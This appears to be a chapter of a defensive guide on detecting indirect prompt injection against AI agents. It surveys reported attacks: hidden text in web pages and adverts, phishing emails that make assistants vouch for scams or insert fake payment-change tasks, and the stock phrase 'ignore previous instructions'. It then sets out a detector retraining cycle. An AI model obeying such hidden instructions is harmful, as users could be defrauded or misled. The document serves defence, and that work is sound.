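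More elaborate attacks do exist. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques that attackers have used to build and hide injections. One page carried a scam advert for "military glasses" and 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. The attempts used methods such as zero-size text, lookalike letters from other alphabets, and encoded instructions that the page decoded only after a delay. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working advert checker.

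Attackers have continued to target payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### Phishing emails with two targets

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both a person and their AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the research. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on sender reputation. It contained a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden text for the assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

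Barracuda also described an invoice with a hidden instruction to add a fake priority task to the assistant's summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would send money to the attacker. An action detector would miss this attack because the assistant only has to write a misleading sentence, and the employee acts on it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the emails were or show how often they worked.

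### What the searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". About half of the 31,206 matches were real injections. That figure measures how reliably the phrases indicate an injection, but not how many injections use other words.

The search method also affects what the injections seem to have in common. Of the injections found, 99% tried to replace the AI's current task, but many of the search phrases were orders to drop the current task. A false statement about a refund would have matched none of the phrases, so the 99% figure can't show that attackers rarely use subtler methods. Google's 32% rise has the same limitation because it covers only injections that contain familiar phrases.

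Public archives also lack pages behind a login, and a website can show an injection to AI agents while showing everyone else a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. Unit 42's examples come from its own monitoring data, so they are also limited to what the company can detect.

### How real attacks differ from the synthetic ones

With these limits in mind, a builder can compare real attacks with the synthetic training set. The calendar assistant's set had equal numbers of attacks for each goal and each style of wording, whereas real injections are much more repetitive and seldom attempt theft. Copying the real proportions into the training data would still be a mistake, because the searches favour crude attacks and the rarest goals do the most harm. Thousands of copies of the random-number order would also teach the detector little more than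 a few would.

The hiding places are more useful to copy. Putting attacks only in visible text leaves out most of the known hiding places. Before adding attacks in hidden text, a builder should check which kinds of hidden text the agent's tools return. If a browser tool discards HTTP headers, injections in headers can't reach the agent.

Converting a page to plain text can make hidden injections harder to spot, because it removes the HTML that shows how they were hidden. Across 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that 3.9% of injections succeeded in plain text and 1.1% in HTML, though part of the difference arose because long HTML pages exceeded some models' limits and produced errors. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before an AI reads a message. It makes sense to run the detector on the original first, since hiding text can be a sign of an attack. Ordinary newsletters and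 web pages also contain hidden text, so the benign training data should include plenty of it.

When the detector raises an alarm, blocking the whole page is safer than deleting only the passages it recognises and passing on the rest. On the page with 24 injection attempts, the detector would need to recognise only one attempt to block them all. If it only deleted passages, any attempt it missed would get through, so each extra copy would give the attacker another chance.

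The phishing emails may require a change to the attack specification. A test that counts an attack as successful only when the agent makes a harmful tool call would record these emails as failed attacks. The builder can add "get the agent to vouch for a message in its summary" to the attacker's goals and judge the summary's text as well as the tool calls.

### Google Workspace's update cycle

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google updates its defences for Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google learns of new attacks from people who attack the products on its behalf, automated attackers, outside researchers rewarded for reporting flaws, and public reports. OpenAI's process for Atlas similarly combines its automated attacker with techniques from real attacks.

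Google's staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, and record its technique and likely harm in a central catalogue. They then assign someone to fix it. A system called Simula generates variants of the catalogued attacks, and Google divides these variants into training and validation sets.

Google can update some defences faster than others. Fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action or cleaning suspicious links, need only a change of settings, so Google can use them to stop an urgent attack while slower work continues. It also retrains its classifiers on the synthetic variants, rewrites the instructions for its prompted language models, and trains Gemini to ignore commands in the content it reads.

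Google tests a new defence by simulating attacks on several Workspace products with the defence on and then off, using the same test material each time. This shows what the defence adds to the complete system, whereas a classifier's score alone might mostly reflect attacks that Gemini would have ignored anyway.

For the invoice email, Google might start with a rule that labels any request to change payment details as unverified. It could then generate versions of the attack with other hiding methods, languages and document types, retrain the classifier on them, and compare how often the false task appears in Gmail summaries with and without the classifier.

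Gavish gives no figures for how many attacks the updated defences stop. The simulations use the newly generated variants, so they mainly measure protection against attacks similar to known ones. Gavish also doesn't say whether variants of the same attack can appear in both the training and validation sets. If they can, the validation results will be too optimistic, as they are with any random split.

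The four listed sources don't include Google's own record of attacks on its users. An operator can add its own logged alarms, reviewed sessions and decoys, which show what attackers are trying against its particular agent.

### Learning from a few examples

Expanding one attack into many variants can work well. In *Rapid Response*, an early study of chat jailbreaks, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one example of each jailbreaking strategy. A language model wrote similar jailbreaks, and the team trained a classifier to block them. This cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks like the examples and more than 15 for a less similar set. The gap suggests that attackers can succeed more often by changing their method. The results also depended on the number and quality of the variants.

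Piet and colleagues later used their ten months of jailbreak data to test retraining the detector each week on its own labels, without any new labels from people. This reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones. But the detector could label a completely new attack as benign, and retraining would then reinforce the mistake.

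They also tried a method that tests what a suspected jailbreak does, rather than how it is worded, by combining it with requests the model should refuse. This method missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some new ones that the retrained detector had missed. An agent's builder could put suspicious text into a test account and check whether the agent obeys it.

New attacks also need harmless counterparts in the training data, as Akhi's encoded prompts showed. A builder who adds the phishing emails should also add urgent but genuine messages, password-protected attachments from real colleagues, and newsletters with hidden text.

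### Score the old detector first

New attacks are the best available test of the existing detector, but only until the builder trains on them. The measured catch rate also depends on how the attacks were found. Suppose the detector flagged 24 real attacks, while decoys and users' reports uncovered eight, four of which the detector had also flagged. The detector caught 24 of the 28 known attacks, or 86%, but 20 of those 28 are known only because the detector caught them. Of the eight found through decoys and reports, it caught four, or 50%.

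The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of attacks. If the two ways of finding attacks are independent, the total is about 24 × 8 / 4 = 48, so about 20 remain undiscovered. Both probably find blatant attacks more easily, which would make the true total higher and the detection rate lower than estimated.

A retraining cycle could then run as follows:

1. Save the complete trace and the original content of each new attack. If the attack is urgent, block it with a fixed rule while the other steps continue.
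2. Reproduce the attack in a test account. Record separately whether the agent read the text, acted on it and achieved the attacker's goal.
3. Group near copies and attacks from the same source. Set some groups aside for testing before writing any variants, and include attacks that people found without the detector's help.
4. Score the old, frozen detector on all the new attacks at its existing threshold. Report the attacks found through its own alarms separately.
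5. Write variants of the training attacks only, with a harmless counterpart for each. Add them to the earlier training data instead of replacing it.
6. Retrain, then choose the new threshold using recent benign sessions that played no part in training.
7. Compare the old and new detectors on the real attacks set aside, every older attack family, hard negatives and a separate set of recent benign sessions. Give a simulated adversary the same number of attempts against each.
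8. Run the new detector in logging mode beside the old one, and read the sessions on which they disagree. Switch only if the new one does better without an unacceptable rise in false alarms, and keep the old one ready in case it has to return.
9. Save a dated copy of the new detector for the next cycle. Once the test attacks have influenced a decision, move them into the training data and set newer ones aside.
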